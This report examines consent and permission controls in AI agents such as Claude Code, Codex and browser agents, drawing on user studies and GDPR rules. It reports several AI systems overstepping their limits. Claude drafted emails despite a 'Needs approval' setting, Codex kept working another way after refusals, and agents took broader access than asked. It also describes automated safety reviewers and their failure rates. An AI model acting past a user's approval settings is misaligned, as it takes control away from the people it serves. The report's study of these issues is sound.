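Michael and Roesner first reviewed 21 research proposals, from 2024 to 2026, for systems that let each user set their own permissions instead of applying the maker's rules to everyone. A maker might, for example, let its agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would be too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Twelve of the proposals try to spare users the work of writing rules, in some cases by predicting the rules from the user's request. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, so most of the systems, as described, would struggle to meet the GDPR's rule on withdrawing consent.

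The researchers then tried five commercial agents: the ordinary chat modes of Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They used new accounts and gave the agents tasks such as drafting and sending an email from a Gmail account made for the experiment. Where an agent had permission settings, they repeated the tasks under each one, then revoked the permission and asked again to see whether the agent still succeeded. Because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next, they reran tests that gave surprising results in fresh sessions. The sample is small, with five products from two companies.

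One of these results concerned Claude's chat mode, which offered three settings for each action in a connected app: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their instruction. They concluded that an automated reviewer was sometimes deciding in the user's place. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

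The log is better evidence than Claude's explanation, because models can give plausible but wrong accounts of their own behavior. The harm was small, since Claude saved a draft but sent nothing, and a person who asks for a draft has arguably already approved it. But the setting was supposed to trigger a prompt, and the only option for a user who wanted one every time was to block Claude's access to the tool.

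Claude Cowork had a different kind of misleading label. When it asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task kept it. To remove it permanently, users had to use their operating system, if it offered a way, or uninstall the app.

Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off by default and had its own setting. But once a user turned it on, it covered every tool in the session, so a developer could not let it decide on routine commands while personally approving anything that used the internet.

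ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission rules for its remote browser, and users of the ordinary chat mode could not approve any action in advance. An automated check also stopped ChatGPT from sending one email that the researchers had requested, because the text imitated a prompt injection attack.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents push people toward one of two extremes: constant prompts, which may wear them out, or an automated reviewer they can hardly see or control.

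### What users approve and what takes effect

In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang reviewed 18 web agents. They presented the paper in April 2026 at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the agents' permissions were too coarse, and the options for revoking them were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also distinguish between "interaction-level" authorization, what the user selects on the screen, and "system-level" authorization, what actually takes effect, and the two did not match in many products.

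Under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, the user chose to approve each draft, but the system treated some instructions as approval. A company can run into the same problem when it sets limits for its staff. OpenAI warns that restricting what ChatGPT may do directly in an app does not necessarily restrict what it retrieves from synced data. An administrator who blocks ChatGPT from opening files in a storage app might reasonably think it cannot access their contents, but ChatGPT could still answer questions from a synced copy.

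This gap makes consent harder to prove. For Claude's chat mode, the kind of session record the EDPB recommends would show that the user had selected "Needs approval", but not whether Claude then asked for approval.

### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In March 2026, it asked for permission by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That month Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan, except for organizations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

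In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. Claude can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, apart from some protected files. The classifier checks most other actions and by default blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data externally, and releasing software to customers. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

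Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Developers might want fewer prompts about routine commands but still want Claude to ask which of two databases they meant. Claude still asks if their instructions explicitly rely on its questions, but developers have to know to include that.

Users who hadn't already chosen a mode learn about the change from a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appears once at the top of the session and links to Anthropic's documentation, where the point about clarifying questions is one sentence in a very long page. On most plans, users who had set a different default are asked once whether to switch, and they keep their setting if they decline.

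Under the reasoning in Planet49, a user who sees the notice and carries on has not consented. Anthropic may not need consent, because the classifier changes who checks Claude's actions but may not change the purpose of the data use. Anthropic can also defend the change on safety grounds, since users approved 97% of the old prompts. Even so, the users who got the new mode without being asked were those who had never looked at the settings.

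Claude Code also offers auto mode when it asks the user about other decisions. Its prompt for a command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves that command and changes how Claude handles later ones in the session. Apple's password prompt also had two effects, but Claude Code discloses both in the option's label and lets the user approve the command alone. When Claude presents a plan, the user can approve it with auto mode or with manual approval of each edit.

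The keyboard shortcut is more likely to mislead users. In a terminal, Shift+Tab cycles through the modes and switches to auto mode without asking for confirmation. If Claude is waiting for approval of a plan, the same keys approve the plan. The EDPB accepts unusual gestures as consent when people know what the gestures mean, which is harder to assume when the meaning depends on what is on the screen.

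A user can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab again, but to change the default mode in a terminal, they have to edit a settings file. Users can also write rules that block an action in every mode, or that force a prompt for it even in auto mode. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules.

Typed instructions are weaker because the classifier has to find them in the conversation each time. If a user writes "don't push" to stop Claude from uploading code, the classifier treats this as a boundary, but it may lose the boundary when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. The AEPD's warning that typed limits only guide an agent therefore applies even when a second model checks for them.

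One prompt in auto mode comes close to what privacy law means by a real choice. The first time Claude uses its file tools to read something outside the working folder, it asks for permission. The user can allow or refuse access, either once or permanently. Anthropic states that Claude keeps working whatever the answer, so a user who refuses loses only the help that depended on those files.

OpenAI made its automated reviewer harder to turn on. For most tasks, OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval", in which Codex works freely in one folder but asks before it uses the internet or leaves that folder. In the ChatGPT desktop app, a user who wants automated review or full access must first enable it in the settings. This adds the mode to a menu but doesn't change existing chats. The user must then select the mode for it to take effect.

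*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer as a separate agent that decides, in the user's place, whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer can make mistakes and that it examines only requests to go outside the sandbox. The reviewer will not stop Codex from reading a user's tax returns if they are in a folder inside the sandbox.

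Developers can get finer control by editing a configuration file. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a policy that divides Codex's requests into five categories, such as leaving the sandbox or gaining new permissions. For each category, Codex either shows the prompt or refuses the request automatically. OpenAI calls this policy "granular", but the categories describe a request's technical source and not its purpose, so a developer could set all five without deciding which purposes to allow.

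### Browser agents

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that clicks, types and fills out forms using the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Users choose "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" or "Skip all approvals" from a menu. The "Manually approve" mode changed considerably during August 2026.

At the start of August, Anthropic's guide described a manual mode in which Claude first wrote a plan listing the websites it would use and its approach to the task. The user could approve the plan or ask for changes, and Claude needed permission to depart from it. By late August, Anthropic offered the plan only in the older version of the side panel. In the new version's manual mode, Claude may ask a question or two, then starts work and requests approval before each action. Users have to switch to this mode because the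 default is "Automatically approve".

For the train booking, the plan might have listed the rail company's site and the user's webmail, and the user could have objected to the webmail before Claude opened anything. Approving such a plan is closer to specific consent than answering a series of prompts, because the user sees the task and its sources together. In the new manual mode, the user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". If the website is a mail service, "Allow all for this website" covers the doctor's letter as well as the old tickets.

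Some limits apply in every mode. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, so it could find the four o'clock train but not pay for it. It must also get explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website or authorizes another service. But the same guide says that in "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask. These statements conflict unless there is an exception that Anthropic doesn't explain, so a user considering this mode can't tell from the guide whether Claude would still ask before the steps that require permission.

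Permission for a website is easier to give than to withdraw. The user gives it by clicking "Always allow actions on this site" at a prompt. To withdraw it, they open the extension, find a menu in the corner of the panel, choose the settings and look for the site in a list. Counting clicks, as California's regulator did with Honda's cookie tool, would show the difference, although California's rule about equal steps may not apply to this choice.

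OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browser's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex. It also retired agent mode and now directs that mode's users to ChatGPT's cloud browser for browser tasks. The cloud browser corrects the most serious gap that Michael and Roesner found.

By default, the new browser asks before using a website, as MacStories reported in August. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. They can also allow or block individual sites. Consequential actions need a separate confirmation, so a user who lets ChatGPT visit the rail company's site must still confirm a ticket purchase there. But users can't use a website rule to allow access to some messages in a mailbox but not others.

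### Connected apps

ChatGPT users can now also preapprove some actions in connected apps, which Michael and Roesner could not do in June. The options OpenAI describes include "Allow read", "Allow low-risk" and "Allow all", and users can set a default. An action may need further review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an invitation, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information.

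Sorting actions by risk in this way protects users better against unwanted actions than against unwanted reading. A person who chooses "Allow read" for their mail probably wants to avoid a prompt for each message, and they will still get one before ChatGPT sends anything risky. Under privacy law, though, ChatGPT already uses special category data when it opens the doctor's letter, even if it does nothing further with it.

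At work, an administrator or colleague may make these choices for the person using the agent. OpenAI lets administrators decide which actions an app can perform and when ChatGPT asks before using it. For Workspace Agents, which staff can build for colleagues, the builder decides when users have to approve an action. An employee who clicks "Approve" is therefore deciding only about actions that an administrator or builder has left for users to approve.

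Anthropic is moving its other products toward fewer prompts. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It will be easier for users to learn that an automated reviewer exists than it was in June, but they now have to opt out if they don't want it. The coding agent's documentation also does not show how every other Claude app will word its prompts. The tests of Claude's "Needs approval" setting and of folder access in Cowork predate this change.

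### Four questions for each product

These products sort permissions by tool, command, folder, website or risk, and none lets users tie a permission to a purpose. A user can let the agent read mail, but can limit this to booking travel only by writing an instruction, which the model may misinterpret.

Model training is the exception, because the makers treat it as a separate purpose. OpenAI puts its "Improve the model for everyone" switch in a different menu from the agent's permissions. The help page for its retired agent mode was inconsistent about the default. According to one passage, OpenAI could use people's content to improve its models unless they had opted out, but according to another, it did so only if they had opted in. Consent based on that page would have been hard to call informed.

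The table below applies four parts of the consent standard to each product. A product that fails one part does not necessarily break the law, because its maker may have another legal ground. The marks for Claude's chat mode and Claude Cowork come from the tests in May and June 2026, and the other marks come mainly from product information published between August and November.

| Product | Are purposes separate? | Are behavior changes disclosed? | Can users refuse one part and keep the rest? | Is withdrawal as easy as consent? |
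|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No: rules cover tools and commands | Partly: a one-time notice links to the details | Partly: users can block single tools, but auto mode also discourages clarifying questions | Partly: a shortcut changes the session, but a new default in the terminal means editing a file |
| Codex | No: rules cover folders, commands and internet access | Yes: each mode has a description, and automated review starts off | Partly: users can refuse single requests, but automated review covers every tool in a session | Yes: users can turn automated review off at any time |
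| Claude in Chrome | No: rules cover websites | Partly: the guide explains each mode but contradicts itself about skipping approvals | Yes: users can refuse single websites or actions | No: allowing a site takes one click and revoking it takes several |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | No: rules cover websites | Yes: it asks by default, and users choose any looser rule | Yes: users can block single websites and refuse consequential actions | Partly: users can block a site or clear its login, but have to go to the settings |
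| ChatGPT's connected apps | No: rules cover levels of risk | Partly: users choose when it asks, but OpenAI judges what is low-risk | Partly: users can allow reading and still review riskier actions, but not exclude single messages | Partly: disconnecting an app leaves earlier chats, files and memories |
| Claude's chat mode | No: rules cover actions in each app | No: a reviewer sometimes replaced the promised prompt | Yes: users can block single actions | Yes: users can change the same setting to "Blocked" |
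| Claude Cowork | No: rules cover folders | Partly: it asked before deleting files, but misled users about when the permission ended | Yes: users can share one folder and withhold others | No: the app had no way to revoke access to a folder |

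## Do finer-grained choices lead people to better decisions?

Privacy law assumes that people who get separate choices will use them to accept what they want and refuse the rest. Agent makers assume something similar when they let users set rules for each tool, folder or website, or approve actions one at a time. Researchers have tested this assumption on phone permissions and cookie notices since the early 2010s, and more recently on agents.

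### Phone permissions and cookie notices

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. The list could be very detailed, since Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, but few people learned much from it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the people they watched, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The lists did help a minority, since a fifth of the people they watched could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

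One alternative was to ask about each access as it happened. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week to see how often such prompts would appear. Apps requested the more sensitive permissions, such as those for location and text messages, about 213 times an hour per person, so asking each time would have meant a prompt roughly every 20 seconds. Three-quarters of all permission requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running.

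At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested access. They would have blocked 35% of these requests, about half of them because they seemed irrelevant to what the app did. One participant, for example, could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

Phones later began asking the first time an app wanted a type of data and reusing the answer. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with the decisions 131 Android users made when their phones asked about individual requests over about a month. Reusing the first answer matched those decisions 84% of the time, while accepting everything at installation matched only 25%. Reusing an answer fails when the circumstances change. The phone asks about a type of data, but the person may care more about what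 it is used for. For example, someone who lets an app use their location to find something nearby may also be letting it use their location for advertising.

Cookie notices request consent for particular purposes, and their design affects whether people give it. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category of cookie or each company separately. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from a notice's first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there reduced it by 8 to 20 points.

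The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) also covers an experiment in which Machuletz and Böhme tested consent notices on 150 students in Germany and Austria. Students who saw a highlighted accept-all button agreed to more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. Listing three purposes instead of one made no significant difference.

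Finer choices clearly changed what people accepted, but this doesn't show that people understood more. Someone who leaves a dozen boxes unticked may have thought about each purpose or may have just wanted to save effort, and the website records the same refusal either way. The result may still be closer to what people want, since few of them ask for tracking. This shortcut is less useful with an agent, which can't complete a task such as buying a train ticket if the user leaves every box empty.

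### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules might spare people both the long list and the constant prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people from overreach. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the task the user gave it, even if its permissions allow the action.

In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry and analyzed the decisions of 113 of them. In sessions of about 11 minutes, participants supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and messaging a roommate. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

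Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval of every action:** the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated reviewer:** a model allowed eight of the actions that belonged to the task and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

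| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 97 of 245 overreaching actions. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with the automated reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed most of the actions the task required.

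The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to about 11. But writing them took time, and Yan found no reliable time saving overall. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because people would write the rules only once.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories, so they had made no decisions in advance. Each of them would see 13 prompts, one for every action except the five that ran automatically.

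Participants therefore had to decide on most of the overreach themselves. Of the 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "do it automatically" rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 led to a prompt. Participants approved 133 of those 199, which means that for about 90% of the overreach that went ahead, a participant had just approved it when prompted.

An "ask" rule makes sense when a category mixes wanted and unwanted actions. For spending money, "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport, while "do it automatically" would have let the agent buy the unwanted lounge pass as well. But Yan points out that mixed categories don't fully explain why participants chose "ask". Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules,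 and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules then said yes more often than the others. They had the highest approval rate for every one of the seven overreach actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules (only people who chose "ask") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
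| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. This matters most for private information, where ten people had chosen "never". It matters less for spending money, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask" and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought the pass, compared with 32% of those who approved every action.

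Writing the rules may have made people feel they already had the assistant under control, but this is a guess because Yan did not collect participants' reasons. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, however much overreach they let through, so a company can't show its settings work by asking users whether they feel in control.

Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Yan counts the call to the airport as overreach because nobody had requested it, but a user may welcome a helpful extra, and nearly everyone did. The pattern remains without the call, although the approval rate falls to 61% with standing rules and 32% with approval of every action. Before the simulated day, participants had also said whether an assistant should ever do things like these. People with standing rules were later asked 56 times to approve a kind of overreach that they themselves had said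 should never happen, and they approved it 24 times. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but probably not all of them did.

The experiment has other limits. Participants did not risk their own money or messages, and they supervised a single scripted day. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited more people only for the standing rules. Among the people recruited first, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was wider, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules. The designs also differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how much each decision covered, so Yan could not isolate the effect of writing rules.

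The results also aren't evidence against fine-grained choices in general. The four categories were coarse, and narrower rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask". People who decided on each action separately had the finest-grained choice and blocked the most overreach, but they had to make only 18 decisions.

### What repeated prompts do to attention

People who use agents for work may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the best-known figure on it: users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Neither that figure nor the later 97% proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are routine. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

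Anthropic has since published a more direct test. It ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

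Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking about 60% of overreach when they approved every action. They read plain-language descriptions instead of computer commands, and supervising the assistant was their only task. Overreach also made up 7 of the 18 actions, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones. Everyday use of an agent is probably closer to the testers' situation, with a rare bad request after many good ones.

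Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers also risked less than developers working on their own code. That might explain why so few refused the command, but not why refusals became rarer as sessions went on. Refusals may have become rarer because the people who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start, although fatigue seems at least as likely.

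Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

Automated review can misjudge what a user has agreed to. In the evaluation that Anthropic published with the 93% figure, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous to finish a task. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Deciding how far a user's agreement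 extends is also the central problem in consent law.

Repeated prompts also seem to change the rules people write. Yan's participants mostly wanted the assistant to ask, but they had not had time to tire of being asked. Among people actively using Claude Code in a terminal in June 2026, 49.5% had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A person could easily go from wanting a prompt for everything to wanting none, without writing the narrower rule that would suit them better.

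*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people about how software practitioners handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably below 48%.

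In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. While 98% were more willing to allow read-only access, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

Fifty-six percent of respondents wanted finer-grained controls, though not necessarily more prompts. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools because they didn't want to have to pay attention all the time.

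### Predicting what a person would choose

If people tire of prompts, software could learn to answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explored this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asking 205 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant. For each piece of data to be shared with a tool, such as a travel-booking service, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

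At least once, 97% of participants shared more than the task required. Participants were careful with obviously sensitive data, and withheld Social Security numbers about 46% of the time even when the task needed them. They were less careful when the purpose was unclear, and shared data 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed the task required it.

These people could decide separately about each piece of data, which is about as fine a choice as a company could offer. They still shared data the task did not need and withheld data it did, because they did not know what the task needed. A user asked "Share your date of birth with the rail company?" is in the same position. They can tell that the information is personal, but perhaps not whether the company needs it to apply a railcard discount.

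Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicted participants' decisions with 85% accuracy, using their earlier answers and those of similar people. Accuracy was 67% when the system had no earlier answers from a person and 78% when it had their answers to one to four queries. When it decided only the quarter of requests it was most confident about, accuracy reached 94%. Such a system could handle the easy cases and leave the rest to the user. If it decided every request, it would allow about 15% of those the user would have refused.

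These figures cover only "always" and "never" answers, because Wu and colleagues left the others out when they trained and tested the system. They provide little evidence about cases in which people want to decide each time, and Yan's participants wanted that for 81% of their rules.

A system that accurately predicts a person's choices may still choose badly, because it can learn their mistakes from past approvals along with their preferences. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure, so repeated approval should not by itself be taken as a wish for the system to keep deciding that way. Under the GDPR, a predicted "yes" would not be consent, because the person has done nothing to express it.

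### Asking less often, at better moments

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the points in a task where an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people usually searched the steps from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the task from there. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, then, the more work the agent has to redo. If an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of 12, it has to repeat eleven steps if the user checks only at the end, but only three if the user checks after step 4.

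Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a mathematical model that places checks where they minimize the expected total time. The model uses the time needed to run a check, find a mistake, and redo a step, along with the probability that a step is correct. Even small error rates add up quickly over many steps, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

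They then had 48 people from a university community supervise agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the points the model had chosen, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Each check was 38% shorter because people had to review only the latest steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

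Nearly all the time saved came in tasks with an early mistake, where the intermediate checks cut total time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. The agents in the experiment made mistakes in roughly one step in ten, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks to save time.

Saving time is a different aim from controlling what an agent may do. If an agent gives out the user's address in step 3, a check after step 4 comes too late to prevent it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work study mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

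Anthropic's usage figures also suggest that people pay more attention at some moments than at others. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than what it lets Claude access. Still, people who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them, and they see each plan while it is still easy to change.

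### How many choices, when, and in what units

The evidence supports using few prompts and reserving them for actions that a user might well refuse, but it does not establish a maximum number. Yan's participants still blocked most overreach in a session of 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers refused very few dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but the two groups were doing different work. A company that adds prompts to be more specific should expect people to read each one less carefully.

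It seems best to ask for permission once the user knows what the task is and before the agent does anything that is hard to undo. Permissions that people accepted at installation rarely matched their wishes, and most of Yan's participants put off deciding when they had to write rules for a day they could not foresee. Users click "Turn on agent mode" at a similarly early stage, before they have described a task.

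People tend to judge a permission request by whether it fits what they are trying to do. Android users objected to access that seemed irrelevant to the app, and 67% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were less likely to allow a request that did not match the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

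Even permission for a single subject, such as travel, can be too broad. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants planning trips with the assistant chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving the calendar but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

Refusals also need a clear scope. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of Codex's requests, after which Codex stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A user who says no may be rejecting one command or the whole approach, and a prompt with a single "Deny" button doesn't show which.

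This supports the GDPR's choice of purpose as the unit of consent, since a purpose is closer than a tool or folder to how people judge requests. Yan suggests that rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data might make deciding in advance easier, but has not tested them.

Software would also have to apply such rules correctly. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into plain-language categories by reading their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools with simulated "never" rules. It failed to block 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. A limit on a folder or website is easier to enforce but tells the user much less about what the agent will do there.

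## Can consent to a change in an agent's behavior be specific and informed?

A user can look inside a folder before sharing it with an agent, but when the user lets the agent work for an hour without asking for approval, neither the user nor the agent's maker can see in advance what it will do. Yet a company that relies on consent has to tell people what they are agreeing to before it uses their data.

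### Why nobody can list the steps in advance

When the user in the train example asks for a ticket, nobody knows yet whether the agent will buy it from the rail company or, if that site is down, from a reseller. If the mail doesn't contain the railcard number, the agent may look in a folder of scanned documents. Under the GDPR, one consent can cover many operations that serve the same purpose, so it doesn't have to list every step. But the user has to know what kind of data the company will use and which companies rely on the consent, and both can depend on the steps the agent takes.

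A company could try to avoid the problem by asking for consent to "whatever the task requires", but the ICO has warned against purposes that broad. The GDPR's recitals allow consent to whole areas of scientific research, but contain no similar provision for AI assistants.

Some agents start without a task. Sataua describes OpenAI's dots, "always on" helpers that people can add to ChatGPT or to workplace tools such as Slack. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). When somebody turns on such an agent, the company may have only a role to describe, such as "personal assistant", and no goal.

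The agent may also hand parts of a task to other software. Jenkins and colleagues note that one agent can combine a model, plugins, a memory and sub-agents that different contributors built or operate. Many agents find their tools while they run, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Yan notes that no central authority verifies that a tool's description covers everything the tool does. In the train booking, a seat-finding tool from a company the user has never heard of might receive the travel date and the railcard number. If that company is a controller and relies on the user's consent, the consent request should have named it.

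Behavior settings may not carry over to the other software either. The setting "Ask before writing to anyone" applies to the user's own agent. A travel company's agent follows that company's settings, so it could write to the friend without asking, unless the software running the user's agent withholds the friend's address.

The provider can replace the model after the user has agreed. The new model may ask for approval less often or search more widely, even if the permissions and mode names stay the same. The EDPB expects companies to ask for consent again if the processing changes considerably. But if the old model opened four emails to book a train and the new one opens forty, the provider could argue that the processing hasn't changed considerably because both models read mail for the same purpose. Jenkins and colleagues say that more research is needed on when a one-time approval is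 enough and how the duty to oversee an agent changes after an update or a new connection. Asking for consent after every update would add prompts that people skim.

If an automated reviewer replaces the prompts, the provider can't say in advance what the reviewer will decide. Yan tested the program that sorts tools into plain-language categories by running it ten times on each of twenty tools. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels across runs. This is limited evidence about reviewers, because Yan chose the difficult tools deliberately and the program classified tools, while a reviewer judges individual actions. Still, users most need to know about the difficult cases, and they can't predict those decisions from a description such as "blocks risky actions".

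### Agreeing to bounds instead of steps

A person can agree to something specific without knowing exactly what will happen. "Spend up to €60 on the fare" is specific even if nobody knows the exact price, because the user can tell what it excludes. A company could similarly describe an agent's behavior by setting limits on what it spends, how long it runs, whom it contacts and what it starts unprompted, and by stating when it must ask the user.

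This would also make updates easier to handle. A new model could take different steps within the same bounds without making the user's agreement out of date. If the company wanted to loosen a bound, it would know it had to ask the user again.

The table applies this idea to the train booking.

| Bound | In the train booking | Would the user understand it? | Could software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
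| Spending cap | One payment of up to €60 | Yes | Yes, if the payment service checks the amount |
| Time limit | Stop at 6 p.m. today | Yes | Yes, by ending the session and its access |
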